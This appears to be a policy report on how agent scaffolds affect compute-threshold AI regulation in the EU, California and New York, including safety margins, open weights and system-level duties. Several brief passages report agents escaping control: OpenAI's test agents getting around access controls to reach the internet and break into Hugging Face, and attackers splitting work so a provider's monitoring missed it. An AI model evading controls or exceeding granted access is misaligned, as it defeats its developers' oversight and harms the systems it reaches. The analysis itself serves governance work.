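| EU, model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations (a presumption), or a Commission decision | All training of the model; a decision can also consider tool use and autonomy |
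| California, frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training and later fine-tuning or modification |

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must usually tell the companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free and open-source models may be exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, the FAQ lists further duties: testing the model, assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, keeps the threshold for presuming systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations. A provider whose model exceeds that threshold can still argue that the model is not among the most advanced.

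California's law, SB 53, applies only from ten times as many operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the catastrophic risks it covers must be foreseeable and material. Two of them depend on agency as well as knowledge: a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the 2025 bill had a narrower liability standard than California's because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Under that wording, a developer could argue that the harm came from an agent loop someone else built. This argument weakens as loops become easier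 to build, because misuse that takes little work is a fairly probable consequence of releasing a model.

None of these counts includes the computation an agent uses when it runs. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A million agents that each processed 50 million tokens would together use 10²⁵ operations, which equals the EU threshold, without changing the model's legal total.

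A scaffold can also substitute for extra training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the search scaffold LATS improved performance on one programming test by more than a tenfold increase in training computation would. On that estimate, a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations and using LATS could match a bare model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ on that test, but only the bare model would fall under the presumption.

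Besides missing some models it should catch, the threshold catches too many others. The chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, most of them well behind the best models, and asked the Commission to consider thresholds based on capability.

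The European Commission can already act on scaffolds by designating a smaller model as having systemic risk. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists scaffolding, reach and scalability as ways that models below the state of the art may pose such risks. Its more recent guidance adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can determine whether it is designated. So EU law doesn't assume that danger depends on the weights alone. But each designation covers one model, and someone has to notice the danger before the Commission can designate the model.

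### What testers must do about scaffolds

The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives the details of testing. Georgetown University's research centre CSET considers the safety and security part far more demanding than current industry practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models, not systems, but signatories accept that they should consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can foresee them.

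Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which can involve better scaffolds, more tools, more computation per task and fine-tuning. They must elicit at least as much capability from the model as the misusers in their own risk scenarios could. They must also test it under conditions similar to those of its expected use, with equivalent scaffolds or tools. These include scaffolds already in use with similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A developer that tested only single answers, although customers run similar models as coding agents, would fall short of this standard.

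How well developers meet it is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported practice of eight developers with these terms. The measures it records include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Five attempts reveal little about rare successes. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, its pass@5 is about 5%, but someone with 300 attempts and a reliable way to check them would succeed about 95% of the time.

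The Code also gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations and calls for enough computing power for long and repeated runs. That may be enough to try several known scaffolds, but outsiders can keep inventing new ones for as long as the model is available.

For this reason, a signatory's duties continue after it tests a model before release. Its report to the EU's AI Office must state the conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. It must update the report if new tools, more computation at run time or new integrations materially undermine that case. If the signatory makes such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

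### How a safety margin works

Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for capabilities the tests failed to bring out and for improvements after the test. ARC Evals, now METR, recommended such a margin in 2024 because the developer might improve the agent before the next round of testing, and reckless or malicious outsiders might do so too, particularly if they stole the weights.

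Suppose a developer has decided not to release any model that people could get to complete 20% of a set of dangerous cybersecurity tasks. In the best scaffold its testers have built, a new model completes 10%. The developer can release it only if

measured result + allowance for later elicitation < 20%.

The developer could base the allowance on how much scaffolds have added in the past. ARC Evals raised GPT-4's success rate from 30% to 38% with better tools and a rating model, an increase of 0.36 in log-odds. The same increase would take the new model from 10% to about 14%, so the developer could release it. On the biology benchmark SpatialBench, LatchBio's scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 38.4% to 61.7%, or 0.95 in log-odds. That increase would take the new model to about 22%, which is over the limit.

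The developer can't tell from its own test which case is the better guide. It can release models that score up to about 15% if it allows for the smaller gain, but only up to about 9% if it allows for the larger one. The stricter rule gives more protection but holds back models that nobody would have made dangerous.

The developer's own scaffold may sometimes be the strongest. Zhang and colleagues report that Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the scaffold SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% in a scaffold from its developer, xAI. If xAI had tested a dangerous ability in its own scaffold, a modest margin might have been enough. But specialists in a field can do better than the developer, as LatchBio's result suggests, and automated search may make this easier. Zhang and colleagues also describe a system that evolves scaffolds, which raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7%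 to 77.0%.

Past gains can't be used to size the margin when the model scores zero. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one ARC-AGI-3 game and 97.1% once a scaffold let it search its earlier moves with code. Log-odds are undefined at zero, so a tester could not have predicted this from increases measured on other models. The tester would have had to study why the model failed and whether a scaffold could supply what was missing.

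A margin also has to last until the next test. For a hosted model, which stays on the developer's servers, that may be six months. If a later scaffold exceeds the margin, the developer can restrict access or add filters while it repeats the assessment. If the weights have been stolen or published, the margin has to cover every scaffold anyone ever builds for the model. No developer can measure that, and the original test becomes less informative the longer the model stays useful.

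Even if scaffolds only expose abilities, models need repeated testing, because the abilities that testers can elicit depend on what people have learned to build. How often to test depends on how much scaffolds can still improve. Gundlach and colleagues think scaffold design may soon settle on the best available designs and progress little afterwards. In that case, a modest margin would be enough. If there is much more to find, especially by automated search, they think regulators and developers will need to track progress in scaffolds as well as models.

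### When somebody else makes the change

If scaffolds add capability, testing the developer's version more thoroughly isn't enough. The danger may come from a tool, an account or a group of agents that the developer never connected to the model, so whoever connects them must bear some responsibility.

The EU has a rule for companies that modify other people's models, but it is based on the amount of computation used in training. A company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Most of the ordinary duties then cover only the change. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the one-third threshold as an indicative criterion, so the Commission could judge a particular case differently.

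Training Toolformer to use tools took only about 0.1% of the original training computation, less than 1/300 of the one-third threshold. A scaffold uses no training computation, so someone could turn a chatbot into an autonomous agent without coming any closer to being a model provider under this test.

California's method is different, but it also doesn't count the compute used to run a model in a scaffold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning, the total passes 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model. Using the same amount to run the model in a better scaffold would not change the total.

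The high threshold for modifiers makes sense because thousands of companies adapt models for harmless purposes, and few could afford a full safety evaluation. The Commission says the rule lets most developers build on existing models without excessive burden. But under this rule, a company that greatly changes what a model can do may have no duty to test it, unless the finished product falls under a system-level rule.

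### A tool-only model in another company's loop

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and licenses it only for answering questions. A second company writes a 50-line loop that gives the model a command line, a list of networks and the goal of finding ways into them. The company sells the result as an automatic security tester, and some customers use it on networks they don't own. The rules that might apply to this case work very differently from one another.

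Under a compute threshold like the EU's, the model stays below 10²⁵ operations both before and after the second company builds its agent. If the developer had trained the model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have had duties from the start, which might have led it to discover the danger. Even then, adding the loop would not change the model's legal status.

A capability threshold works better if the developer tests the model in an agent loop. Under the Code's terms for models with systemic risk, a licence that forbids agents would be a weak excuse for skipping that test, because companies use similar models as agents and forbidding that use doesn't rule it out. Even in a good test, the model might complete 15% of dangerous tasks, below a limit of 20%, and the second company might later reach 26% with a scaffold nobody had tried.

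A third possible rule is a ban on agentic training, which teaches a model to pursue goals over many steps. The developer in this example could comply completely. The ban might still make the second company's agent worse, because persistence and recovery from mistakes now come partly from training. Post-training accounted for most of GPT-4's success in ARC Evals' agent tests, but a ban would probably remove only part of that gain, since some of it came from learning to follow instructions, which developers could presumably still teach.

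Such a ban would be hard to define, because training a model to repair programs until their tests pass makes it both a better programmer and a better agent. It also would not prevent a scaffold from drawing agency from a model trained only to predict text.

Of the four rules, only a system-level rule gives the second company a duty because it built and sold an agent. The rule could require the company to test the agent, keep logs, check that customers own the networks they list, and have a person approve each attempt to break in. Current EU law might not require any of this, since it classifies systems mostly by their purpose, and a tool for testing networks isn't necessarily high-risk. A system-level rule would have to depend on the agent's access and autonomy rather than its purpose.

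The licence gives the developer a right to object if a customer breaks its terms, and the developer may cut that customer off. EU law helps a little, because it requires developers to pass on their acceptable-use policies to the companies that build on their models. But a breach of licence is a private matter between those two companies, and the owners of the networks on the list aren't party to it.

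### Hosted models and open weights

Whether these rules can be enforced depends on who holds the weights. The table shows the same example for a hosted model that the second company reaches through an interface and for a model with open weights that anyone can download.

| Rule | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The loop makes no difference | The loop makes no difference |
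| Capability threshold | The developer can retest, add filters or cut the company off | The developer can retest but can't recall the copies |
| Ban on agentic training | The developer decides what further training customers may do | Anyone with enough hardware can add the training that the developer left out |
| System-level rule | The developer's records can help a regulator find the company | The regulator has to find the company some other way |

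The developer of a hosted model can partly enforce the tool-only licence by technical means. It can limit how many requests a customer sends, refuse certain tool calls, and look for accounts that send hundreds of requests an hour with no person typing. These checks are not conclusive, because the second company could spread its requests over many accounts, and an honest customer who summarises thousands of documents overnight would look much like one breaking the licence. But the developer sees every prompt and can change its rules when a new kind of scaffold appears.

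When the weights are open, the developer has no technical means of enforcing the licence. The second company can run the model on its own machines, remove any refusals by fine-tuning, and leave no record with the developer. EU law accordingly gives open models no exemption from the systemic-risk duties, and the European Commission lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safety measure. Model-level rules can't have much effect after the weights are published, so the decision to publish should have the widest safety margin.

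Openness also helps with testing, because outside researchers can try many more scaffolds on a model they can download and may find a dangerous one that the developer missed. They can then warn people who run the systems at risk, although nobody can withdraw the model. A developer can get part of this benefit more safely by giving selected researchers early access to a hosted version with fewer safeguards. The Code requires signatories to offer independent evaluators something similar after release.

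### Objections to system-level rules

The most obvious objection is that a loop is too easy to write. A government can't license every short program that calls a model, and trying to keep such code secret would be pointless.

A system-level rule can instead control the other things an agent needs besides the loop, such as a model, computing power, and accounts or tools through which to act. Most of these come from companies that a regulator can identify. A hosting company can refuse a customer it can't identify, and a bank can require a person to confirm a payment, no matter who wrote the software that requested it. These controls work whether the skill came from the weights or the scaffold. They work less well when an agent can find a way around them, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached the internet in July 2026.

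Enforcement is a harder problem. Millions of people can run agents, many of them abroad, and criminals won't comply with duties such as risk assessments. Deployer duties can at most reduce the number of carelessly protected systems and accounts that criminals can take over. But much of the danger may come from lawful users, since a company that gives an agent access to its customer records or production servers can do serious harm by accident. Such companies are easy to find, have insurers and reputations, and often comply with similar rules for other software.

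For deliberate misuse, monitoring by the model's provider is more promising. The Code's examples include filtering inputs and outputs, and watching software repositories and public forums to see how people use a model. Signatories must also make it easier for companies that build on their models to report serious incidents. Anthropic could disrupt the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. However, monitoring was limited because the attackers had divided the work into tasks that each looked routine. To notice an operation like that, a provider has to look at patterns across many requests, which raises questions about customers' privacy.

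Critics also say that system-level rules would cover ordinary software. A law that defined an agent as any program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on the results would include a script that sorts a shop's email every hour. The EU avoids this by regulating certain purposes and leaving most systems alone, but this approach also leaves out a general-purpose agent with broad access.

Lawmakers could instead base the duties on what an agent can access without a person's approval. The email script can move messages between folders, and its mistakes are easy to reverse. An agent that can run commands on other people's computers or move money should need more care, even if its loop is shorter. This approach would spare most ordinary software. However, regulators would have to keep revising the list of risky kinds of access, and companies would have an incentive to describe the access they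 grant as narrowly as possible.

The duties could also fall on the wrong company. A small firm that builds a scaffold usually can't see how the model was trained or what it did in the developer's tests, so it may be unable to judge the risk. The EU's documentation rules reduce this problem by requiring developers to describe a model's capabilities and limitations, though some open models are exempt. Zhang and colleagues propose that every score come with a description of the scaffold used. This would also help, because the firm could then see whether the developer had tested anything like its own product.

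### Regulating the developer as a whole

Another approach, entity-based regulation, is to regulate the company that develops the most advanced models instead of each model or system. Inspectors could look at how the company trains its models, which scaffolds it builds, how it tests both together, and how it uses them internally. They wouldn't have to settle whether a dangerous ability came from the weights or the scaffold, because the same company would be responsible for both.

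California's SB 53 attaches only partly to the model. A developer has to train a frontier model to come under the law, but the heavier duties depend on the developer's size. According to BillTrack50, large developers with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the framework covers the whole enterprise, including the security of unreleased weights and the internal use of frontier models.

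Internal use matters because a company may run its most capable agents before it sells them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, so there was no customer or outside deployer for a system-level rule to apply to. A test required before a model goes on the market can come too late in such a case. The EU's Code partly addresses this, because signatories also agree to assess risks during development and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

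Regulating the developer also leaves gaps. The second company in the example above trains no models, so it isn't a frontier developer, however dangerous its scaffold is. A small laboratory could publish the weights of a capable model while earning almost no revenue. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risks and require more legislation. Better scaffolds could make this happen sooner by letting older or cheaper models do what only the newest ones could do before.

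Entity-based rules fit best where developers keep their models on their own servers and also build the leading agents. They cover less of the danger if most of it comes from many small companies using open-weight models. In that case, the remaining options are duties on deployers and controls on access.

### The security of scaffolds

A company-wide rule can also protect scaffolds, which security rules have mostly overlooked. Both SB 53 and the EU's Code require developers to protect unreleased weights. The Code's recommended measures include keeping a register of every device that stores the weights and encrypting them in transit. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a good scaffold may also need protection, perhaps as much as the model. They note that the code behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March.

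How much a leak matters depends on how closely the scaffold fits its model. If a developer has trained the two together, a thief who steals only one gets less than the full performance. If the scaffold works well with any model, a leaked scaffold could improve many models, including open ones with no safeguards. Gundlach and colleagues suggest making scaffolds depend on tools that run only on the servers of the developer or another legitimate organisation, so that a stolen copy is of little use on its own.

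The results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 suggest that good scaffolds aren't usually tied to particular models, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did better in outside scaffolds than in their own developers' scaffolds. That would make a leaked scaffold more useful to a thief. But developers have less to protect in general-purpose scaffolds, because capable ones are already public. The case for secrecy is stronger for specialised scaffolds that contain rare knowledge, such as one that a developer's experts have built to test whether a model can help design a pathogen. A developer that follows the Code well will have to build such scaffolds and keep them as secure as the weights they were built to test.

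Scaffolds also complicate one of the Code's exemptions. A developer doesn't have to meet the security commitment for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. But the ranking of two models can change with the scaffold, so a closed model that looks inferior to an open one in a plain loop may be more dangerous than it in a specialised scaffold. A developer relying on the exemption should compare the models using the strongest scaffold it can find for each.
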